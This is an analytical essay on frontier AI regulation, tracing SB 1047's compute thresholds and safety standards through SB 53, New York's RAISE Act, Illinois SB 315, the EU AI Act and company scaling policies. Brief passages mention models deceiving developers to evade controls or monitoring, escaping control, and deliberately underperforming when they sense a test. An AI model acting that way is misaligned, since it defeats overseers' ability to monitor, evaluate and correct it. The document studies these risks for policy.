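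The rule would have been hardest on open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download and so can't control who fine-tunes them. In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This was one of a batch of amendments, many along lines Anthropic had suggested, according to *Guide to SB 1047* by thezvi, a blogger who went through the August text clause by clause.

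At the time, 3×10^25 FLOP cost about $30 million, so the $10 million condition would have had no effect until prices fell by two-thirds. After that, it would have protected small firms that fine-tune other people's models, while leaving the original developers responsible for more of what those firms did.

The privacy committee also decided who could change the thresholds later. It thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be capable of causing a critical harm (the bill's term for the catastrophes on its list). But it could imagine a future model trained with 10^25 FLOP that was capable of one, and 10^26 FLOP models that were harmless. It therefore let a proposed state body, the Frontier Model Division, reset the FLOP thresholds from 2027. The division would have to follow the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and only the legislature could change the $100 million test.

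This gave the division power over who was regulated, so the committee put a five-member board above it, with seats for industry, academia and open-source developers. The August amendments abolished the division and gave its power over the FLOP thresholds to California's Government Operations Agency. They also enlarged the board to nine members, adding seats for experts on weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and AI safety. Legislators had agreed on a threshold for about two years, after which the board's members would take over the debate about where to set it.

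The agency's power to change the threshold would have been limited, though. thezvi expected 10^26 FLOP to cost well under $100 million by 2027, so the dollar figure would determine which models were covered. If so, the agency could raise the effective threshold but not lower it. If 10^26 models became cheap and proved dangerous, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover them, as the privacy committee acknowledged.

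### Is computation a good stand-in for danger?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds on technical grounds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because better data and methods let small models overtake larger, older ones. Newsom similarly objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so.

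A compute threshold can cover a large model that is harmless or miss a small one that is dangerous. How much it matters that a harmless model is covered depends on what the law requires. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about the process they must follow, such as registering a model or reporting on its risks. If a registration rule covers a harmless model, a company does some unnecessary paperwork, which they consider negligible compared with the risks at stake. A rule that stops a company from deploying a model requires a much more careful weighing of costs and benefits.

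Casper and colleagues accept that computation and cost can be poor proxies for risk. But they think these may be the only workable ones until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well, and they cite a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler in support. Heim and Koessler recommended using computation as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training starts, and the filter excludes nearly every small firm and university.

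This seems a good answer to the first error. Most of SB 1047's duties were paperwork, and even the ban on releasing a model depended on the risk it posed. The computation threshold determined only who had to assess that risk. It is a weaker answer to the second error, because a filter does nothing about the models it lets through. The early performance clause would have caught small models that were as capable in general as large ones, though probably not a specialised model that was good only at designing pathogens. Removing that clause therefore made Newsom's objection more accurate than it would have been in March.

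Newsom could have asked for a lower threshold or a second test for small models. It is odd to reject a law for covering too little unless a partial law would do harm. He thought it might, by giving the public a false sense of security and holding back innovation.

The open-weight objection is different because it concerns how the bill treated a way of releasing models, whatever their size. Brookings cites evidence that determined people could strip the safeguards from the best open-weight models of the time in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. In the earlier example, this means the effectiveness of misuse safeguards (e) is close to zero once the weights are public. A jury might therefore decide that a developer who published the weights of a dangerous model had not taken reasonable care. The bill could have made such a release hard to defend in court, even though it did not ban open release.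 Supporters of open release could reasonably object to that, so the argument about what the bill covered was partly about how much safety it required.

### From excluding the danger to taking reasonable care

In the March version, a developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training. To make one, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. A developer that couldn't do this had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, and test again after training. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not train the model or, later, release it.

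CalChamber called this a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model to test it but, on CalChamber's reading, could not train it until it had made the determination. The Senate committee replied that CalChamber had misread the bill. According to the committee, a developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination, and if it could not, it could still train the model by adopting the safeguards. The committee thought most developers would not be able to make the determination before training.

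The wording then softened. In a marked-up text on LegiPlex, the determination becomes a "limited duty exemption", and "provide reasonable assurance" replaces "reasonably exclude the possibility". The bill defined reasonable assurance as short of full or practical certainty. A developer could also claim the exemption if it expected its model to be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities.

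In June the privacy committee made the bill stricter by removing the exemption. As one reason, it quoted the catch-22 raised by CalChamber, an opponent of the bill. It also argued that because the bill assumed advanced models above a certain size were inherently risky, exempting some of them made little sense.

This also changed what the compute threshold did. Until June, a developer whose model crossed the threshold had to consider whether the model was dangerous, and its judgement about the model's capabilities determined whether most of the duties applied. After June, every developer above the threshold had to write a protocol and assess the risks, however harmless its model looked. This strengthened the case against using computation as a proxy for danger, though the extra work for a harmless model was mostly testing and documentation.

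The committee also rewrote a clause about marginal risk. Earlier versions counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could just as easily have used a knife. It replaced this test with a narrower exception for harms caused by information that was already public. It admitted that the new exception was also imperfect, since the public information might have come from another advanced AI.

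In August, an amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" in the bill with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, which already applied to AI developers. Courts have centuries of precedent on what reasonable care means. Brookings judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain.

Anthropic's influence was clearest in the rules on enforcement. It had sent the legislature a "support if amended" letter in July, and Brookings reports that it asked for limits on when the attorney general could act. According to both committees, earlier versions of the bill already required harm or an imminent threat to public safety for injunctions and damages. But the attorney general could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation, apparently without waiting for harm. The August version required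 actual harm or an imminent risk for civil penalties too.

Accounts differ on how much power the attorney general had left. According to Brookings, the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent practices until a critical harm had happened or was imminent, a change it says significantly weakened the bill. In thezvi's reading, the attorney general could still seek an injunction earlier if a developer failed to take reasonable care. Either way, a careless developer would not have faced a fine until harm had occurred or was imminent.

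The optimist and the pessimist would value this change very differently. An optimist expects no harm, so a penalty that depends on harm costs almost nothing. For a pessimist, the penalty has some value as a deterrent, but not much against the worst outcomes, because no one could collect fines or damages after human extinction. The fine for a first violation involving a $100 million model would also be at most $10 million, with damages on top.

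### The same doubtful test under each standard

These standards differ most clearly in the earlier invented example, where test results leave a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability and safeguards cost $1 billion.

Under the March wording, the developer would have to "reasonably exclude" the capability. It can't do that if there is a 30% chance the model has the capability, so it needs safeguards. The optimist and the pessimist should agree on this even though they disagree about how dangerous the capability is, because the question is only whether the model might have it. The optimist would still think the safeguards are a waste of money.

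The exemption with "reasonable assurance" would probably lead to the same result at 30%. The two wordings might differ at, say, 5%, since a developer could be reasonably assured that a model lacks a capability without being able to exclude it.

From June 20 the developer instead needed reasonable assurance that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk. It could therefore release a model that might well have the capability, if its safeguards were good enough. But its protocol had to specify in advance which tests and results would give this assurance. If a doubtful result fell short, the developer would have to test further or strengthen its safeguards until it had a positive case for safety.

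Under a standard of reasonable care, a court would focus more on the developer's conduct, including the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, and how thoroughly it investigated the risks. A developer that did all this well might release a model while still unsure whether it was safe, and would have a good defence if the model turned out to be unsafe.

American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Someone is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is very close to the safeguard rule in the earlier example. At a 30% chance, the pessimist calculates that the safeguards would save $4.8 billion (30% of $16 billion), so leaving them out is negligent. The optimist calculates $0.48 billion,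 which is less than the safeguards cost, so leaving them out is reasonable.

Courts don't usually do this arithmetic, and every version of the bill included the phrase "unreasonable risk", so none of them avoided the disagreement entirely. But the August wording made the outcome depend more on how dangerous people think the capability is than the March wording did. The March wording required safeguards even where an optimist saw no need for them, which made it easier to apply consistently but harder for an optimist to accept.

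What counts as reasonable care also depends partly on what other developers do. The June version of the bill told the state to draft model jury instructions under which jurors would consider whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of comparable developers. This comparison works well if most of the industry is careful, but a developer that is lax about catastrophic risk will compare well if most others are lax too.

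### Which objections rested on mistakes?

Some opponents objected to things the bill did not require. Brookings identified four common misrepresentations. The first was that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers said would be virtually impossible to do. The bill at the time required reasonable assurance and expressly did not require certainty. Brookings thinks the mistake probably helped get the reasonable assurance standard removed from the bill.

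The second concerned prison. Developers had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that they could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Perjury in California means stating as true something you know is false, so an honest mistake about a model would not count. The August amendments nevertheless replaced the perjury provision with civil liability.

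The third was the "kill switch", the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that it would destroy open-source AI, since developers lose control of a model once they release it. Brookings treats this point as ambiguous. From June the bill limited the requirement to copies "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" among the things to be shut down, without that limit. The final version added the limit there too, so Li's reading at least exposed a drafting problem.

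The fourth mistake, probably the most widespread, was to suggest that the bill would burden small developers. A developer below the computation and cost thresholds had essentially no duties. The trade group Chamber of Progress, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Li all made this mistake, and Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs".

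Correcting these mistakes would not have ended the fight. Brookings itself lists real disagreements, such as whether to regulate the development of models or their uses. CalChamber's complaint that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications did not rest on a misreading. Some of the mistakes also came from vague terms, which people interpreted according to their expectations. For example, someone who expected a zealous prosecutor could read "reasonable assurance" as something close to proof.

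### Did views of catastrophic risk predict what people wanted?

If the relocation argument is right, people who feared catastrophe should have wanted a low threshold and a demanding standard, and people who didn't should have wanted the opposite. The letters and public statements about SB 1047 allow only a rough check, because the people who wrote them had chosen to campaign.

Among people with the strongest views on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, those views predicted support for the bill quite well. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, had organised the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed the statement and backed the bill. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill and dismissed the threats behind it as "speculative fiction".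 Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, organised a letter to Newsom arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

They did much worse at predicting where people wanted the compute threshold. The sponsors defended a threshold that left out every existing model, and presented this as a strength. Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, stressed that covered models did not yet exist publicly. CalChamber, which opposed the bill, complained that the threshold missed dangerous small models but did not ask for a lower one.

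One explanation is that both groups were thinking about whether the bill would pass. A high threshold made the bill easier to defend, and the complaint about small models made it look badly designed. The sponsors may also have thought the danger could begin at around 10^26. In either case, the threshold people said they preferred did not simply reflect how worried they were.

The idea that disputes over AI risk reappear in the choice of thresholds and safeguards better explains the disagreements over how much safety was enough and what counted as harm. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, supported the bill but wanted it to be stricter, as one would expect from a group pessimistic about AI risk. It asked for audits by the state or by independent experts, comparing the existing arrangement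 to companies grading their own homework. It also wanted to remove the $500 million damage threshold, which it called "remarkably high".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the same extinction statement as Hinton and Bengio, but the company asked for weaker enforcement before harm occurs. Anthropic would have had to comply with the law, and a developer can also worry about AI while doubting that a state agency could tell good safety practices from bad ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the statement too, but OpenAI opposed the bill in August, arguing that the federal government should set the rules.

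Many others gave reasons that had little to do with the probability of catastrophe. CalChamber (2024) agreed that safe AI development was important but argued that the federal government was already dealing with it. Its coalition warned of inconsistent state rules. Li objected to the shutdown requirement mainly out of concern for open-source AI, and her objection would apply whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 20%.

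Both supporters and opponents of the bill raised concerns about competition. Chamber of Progress argued that it would entrench the largest AI companies. Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, supported it partly because an early version required those companies to publish their prices and treat customers equally, though these rules were removed in August. The two sides would have disagreed about the bill even if they had agreed on how dangerous AI was, so none of this was a dispute about AI risk reappearing in the choice of a threshold.

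Newsom is hard to classify as an optimist or a pessimist. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he also called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted by Casper and colleagues). He seems to have accepted that the state should require safeguards in some circumstances, but rejected model size as the test for when they apply and the evidence for this particular set of safeguards. He then convened a working group on frontier models to develop an alternative, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill.

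## What did the laws passed after SB 1047 do about thresholds and safeguards?

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the less strict bill. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois later passed laws that copy much of it word for word. The EU adopted its AI Act in mid-2024, before the veto, but the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025.

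All four laws use training computation to identify the most advanced models. They differ more on who decides whether such a model is safe enough.

| Law | Who has to comply | Who can move the line | Who decides how safe is safe enough | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers over 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The developer, in its own framework | In force since January 2026 |
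| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | The legislature, with yearly advice from a new state office | The developer, in its own framework | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency | The developer, with outside audits of compliance | Registration from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
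| EU AI Act | Developers of models presumed risky above 10^25 FLOP, and others the European Commission designates | The Commission | The developer first, but the Commission can overrule it | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

### Who has to comply

SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets two tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the developer must also write and follow a safety framework. Only these larger developers can be fined under the act, so a smaller one faces no fine for ignoring its reporting duties.

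SB 53 replaced SB 1047's second test, the cost of training, with a test of revenue, which changes which companies are fully covered. A start-up that raised billions from investors and trained an enormous model before selling anything would have come under SB 1047, but would have only the lighter duties under SB 53. Revenue is a good guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, but a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Unlike the cost test, though, the revenue test does not loosen as computing gets cheaper.

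SB 53 also has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It adds the compute from a developer's own later training to the original total, and seems to cover only developers who used more than 10^26 FLOP themselves. A small firm that adapts somebody else's model should therefore not be covered.

SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the FLOP thresholds itself, but SB 53 lets California's Department of Technology only recommend changes, starting by January 2027. The department has to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify, which will tend to favour simple numbers over judgements about capability.

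The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), has the same FLOP and revenue figures. It lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules and add reporting requirements, but does not expressly let it change either figure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) likewise has a state agency recommend updates.

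The EU's threshold is lower and more flexible. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable or influential. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. As with SB 1047's early performance clause, a developer whose model is below the threshold can't be sure that the rules won't apply.

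### What the numbers catch

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training took about 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and about 4.6×10^26 for xAI's Grok-3. GPT-4 is therefore at twice the EU's threshold but a fifth of California's, while Grok-3 is at 46 times the EU's and 4.6 times California's. The choice between the two thresholds would have determined whether a law covered GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, but it makes no difference for a model the size of Grok-3.

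The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wants a far lower threshold. Its draft international agreement, from November 2025, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the ban would allow, and training Grok-3 took about 460 times as much.

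MIRI's draft is meant to stop further progress towards superintelligence while letting people keep using today's AI. The main argument for such a low limit is that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, and that better algorithms keep reducing the amount. A limit with a real safety margin therefore has to be below the amount used for many models that have already proved harmless.

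Of these three, the ones with lower thresholds have harsher rules. MIRI's draft has the lowest threshold and bans anything above it, the EU requires developers above its threshold to reduce the risk, and California has the highest threshold and mostly requires disclosure. One might expect the opposite, because a harsher rule does more harm when it catches a harmless model by mistake. But someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely would want both a low threshold and a harsh rule, so MIRI's draft is what we would expect if the relocation argument is right.

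The gap between the EU and California is much weaker evidence. SB 53 has the same number as SB 1047, and legislators may have kept it because it was familiar and few people objected to the number itself.

### How safe is safe enough?

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The law sets no probability of such an incident above which a developer must hold a model back.

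California's SB 53 leaves capability thresholds and safeguards to the developer, whose framework must describe how it defines the thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews their "adequacy" before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. New York's law requires the description to be "in detail," but neither law sets a standard of adequacy.

Once a company has published a framework, though, its voluntary if-then commitments become enforceable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a late draft of the Illinois General Assembly act had the same figures. OpenAI has already faced a complaint that it broke its framework.

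As a result, two companies can do the same thing and only one of them break the law. In the earlier invented example, the pessimist put the threshold at capability level 2 and the optimist at level 3. Suppose each runs a company and writes that threshold into its framework, and both then release a level 2 model without safeguards. Only the pessimist's company has broken the law. A company that wants to avoid fines therefore has a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely.

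A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not prevent a developer from raising a threshold that its next model is about to cross, though the justification would be public and a misleading one could bring a fine.

SB 1047's duty of care survives in SB 53 only as a remark. The legislature's findings state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no operative clause requires it. (Ordinary negligence law still applies, since the act leaves other legal duties alone. A court may therefore have to decide what was adequate after all, once somebody has been hurt.)

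SB 53 contains one trigger of the kind pessimists have asked for. A developer must report within 15 days if its model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The New York and Illinois laws allow 72 hours. None of the three laws requires the developer to pause.

The EU goes further than this by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate" that risk, whatever their own policies contain (AI Act, Article 55). A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter writes a framework, defines tiers of risk mostly by capability, sets its own criteria for when the risk is acceptable, and goes ahead only if the model meets them.

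So far this resembles SB 53, since the company still chooses the criteria. But the Commission can do its own evaluation of the model. If it finds serious grounds for concern, it can require more safeguards, and Article 93 lets it restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so its strictness will depend a great deal on who runs the Commission.

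### Did these laws pass because they dropped the standard?

The three state laws may have succeeded where SB 1047 failed because legislators gave up any binding standard of adequacy. They kept a numerical threshold but otherwise settled for disclosure, audits and thresholds that developers choose themselves.

California's SB 53 keeps SB 1047's focus on the largest models, which Newsom had criticised in his veto message, but drops the duty to take reasonable care. He may have objected less to a crude threshold when crossing it led mostly to paperwork. But SB 53 also dropped the shutdown requirement and followed a report from Newsom's own working group, either of which could explain his different response.

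New York is closer to a direct test because one bill existed in both forms. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Salib (2025) writes in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that this version required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that would kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. PYMNTS reported that it also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

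Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the basis of an agreement to change it, according to her memorandum (in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 repealed the original article, including the ban, and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The final version also left out third-party audits and lowered the fines, according to MultiState. Under the original bill, the attorney general could have sought fines of $10 million to $30 million.

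This supports the explanation only for governors. New York's legislature had passed a ban on unreasonable risk, just as California's had passed SB 1047, so legislators were willing to vote for a binding standard. Hochul's stated objection was also to vagueness, and the new text removes the requirement that had raised the question of how safe a model must be, without being any more specific about the answer.

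Before she complained about vagueness, Salib had argued that the same complaint applies to almost any law, and that a broad standard has advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions. The critics he was answering accepted that AI could cause large disasters and that targeted rules were needed, but they still opposed both RAISE and SB 1047. They wanted a federal law, and two of them worried that one state's view of the right trade-off might not represent the country's.

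OpenAI's change of position also fits the explanation. It opposed SB 1047 but has endorsed the approach the three states now share as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The FLOP threshold was the same in SB 1047 and the three states' laws. However, OpenAI had asked for federal rules in 2024, and may now support state laws partly because they match one another.

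Utah's HB 286 dropped the standard but still died in the Senate. It had the same 10^26 threshold, put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, and required them to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent. It also had child-safety rules and let whistleblowers sue, so it went beyond disclosure. But the administration was fighting state AI laws in general at the time, so a softer standard would probably not have won it over.

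The EU did not need to drop the standard either, since it passed a duty to mitigate risk along with the power to withdraw a model. The Code of Practice arguably softens the duty by letting companies propose their own criteria, but a regulator can reject those criteria, and the American laws give no regulator that power. The explanation fits three American states and their governors fairly well, but it doesn't work as a general account of which AI laws can pass.

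### What outside auditors would check

Illinois restored the kind of audit that New York had dropped. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. It gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes work as intended.

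Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but they do much less to fix a weak one. If a company sets its threshold at level 3, the auditor checks whether it did what it promised at level 3, and has no clear mandate to object that the threshold should have been level 2. The auditor may recommend improvements, but only to how the company ensures compliance.

As introduced in California's 2025–26 session, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. These bodies would have had to judge whether a developer had reduced its risks acceptably, and so would have set the standard that SB 53 leaves out. Optimists and pessimists would then have had reason to argue over which bodies the attorney general approved. AB 1405, as introduced in the same session,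 would have made auditors enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires. This would have made auditors more accountable without specifying how much safety they should demand.

### What Congress might change

By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. The main attempts to override them were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses the 10^26 threshold. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those three areas make up most of what California, New York and Illinois require.

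The politics changed in November, when, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. On November 19 Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text.

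At a panel on December 1, a trade group's chief executive called for a consistent national standard, while the director of a privacy group wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, opposed broad preemption. But he thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

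A floor would leave someone to decide which state laws are "more protective". Illinois's audit requirement would presumably count as more protective than a federal law without one. But suppose a state required only disclosure for models above 10^25 FLOP, while the federal law required audits above 10^26. People who think the smaller models are dangerous would call the state law more protective, but others would say it only adds paperwork for harmless models.

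## How do AI developers decide that a model has crossed a capability threshold?

California, New York and Illinois let developers define their own capability thresholds, so someone at each company has to decide whether a model's test results fit the company's description of a dangerous capability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The board usually hears about the decision afterwards, but it must approve any decision that depends heavily on marginal risk.

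If the relocation argument is right, their views of AI risk should influence the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. But these people also have test results to go on, and their company could lose money if they decide that it has, a stake that the optimist and the pessimist in the earlier example did not have.

### The words that carry the judgement

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in three areas. The table uses the paper's quotations for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy for Anthropic.

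| Area | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making them, compared with the tools of 2021 | Give actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
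| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them against "reasonably hardened" targets | Give "sufficient uplift" to high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | Replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | Speed up AI progress "substantially" from historical rates |

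Evaluators can't apply words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" without a view of what stops people from making weapons now. A model that explains the steps clearly is a significant help if the main obstacle is knowledge, but it may help very little if the obstacle is laboratory skill. Anterola and colleagues think the three biological thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but they warn that the companies agree only on the wording.

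Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each new model with the previous one already on the market and conclude every time that the new one adds little.

The AI-research thresholds look more exact. Anterola and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up can amount to the same thing if both companies start from the same normal pace. A year at double speed produces two years of progress, one more than usual. Three months at five times the normal speed produce fifteen months of progress, also a year more than usual. But this assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires two extra years of progress.

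Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its previous policy described destructive cyber capabilities that might need a threshold but left the details undecided, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the subject. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" in cyber and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of "High", but Anthropic's policy did not require a response. Anthropic was still testing for cyber capabilities and could restrict a model if it chose to.

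Other companies' policies are vague as well. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed the score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic's May 2025 policy, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds.

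None of the companies expressed its acceptable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figure for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both companies gave a severity (L in the earlier example) but no probability (p), and their severities differ at least tenfold.

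The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, and Stelling and colleagues scored only what the companies had put in writing. A company could score well with a precise threshold that was much too high. SaferAI, the nonprofit that ran the study, had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Precise thresholds don't always last. xAI's draft framework included some, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published in August, left them out. xAI may have removed them for reasons other than Grok 4 exceeding them, but a vaguer threshold would have been easier to keep.

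### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. These include filters that check requests and answers for weapons content, limits on who can be exempt from those filters, and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a weapon, although it had not established that the model could do so.

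Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had placed the burden of proof on the company, which had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. An optimist and a pessimist who accept this rule should reach the same verdict on a doubtful model, as they should under the March version of SB 1047.

The evidence was doubtful. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, help from Opus 4 raised participants' scores for written laboratory protocols to 1.82 times the baseline. For Opus 4.5, released that November, the figure was 1.97, just below a preset warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, so the differences may be noise. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do worse than it could.

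Models did better on written questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, experts score about 22%, and GPT-5.5 scored about 52% in 2026. But written tests are weak evidence of how much a model can help with practical steps, such as getting the materials, preparing the agent and spreading it.

Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced its rewritten policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

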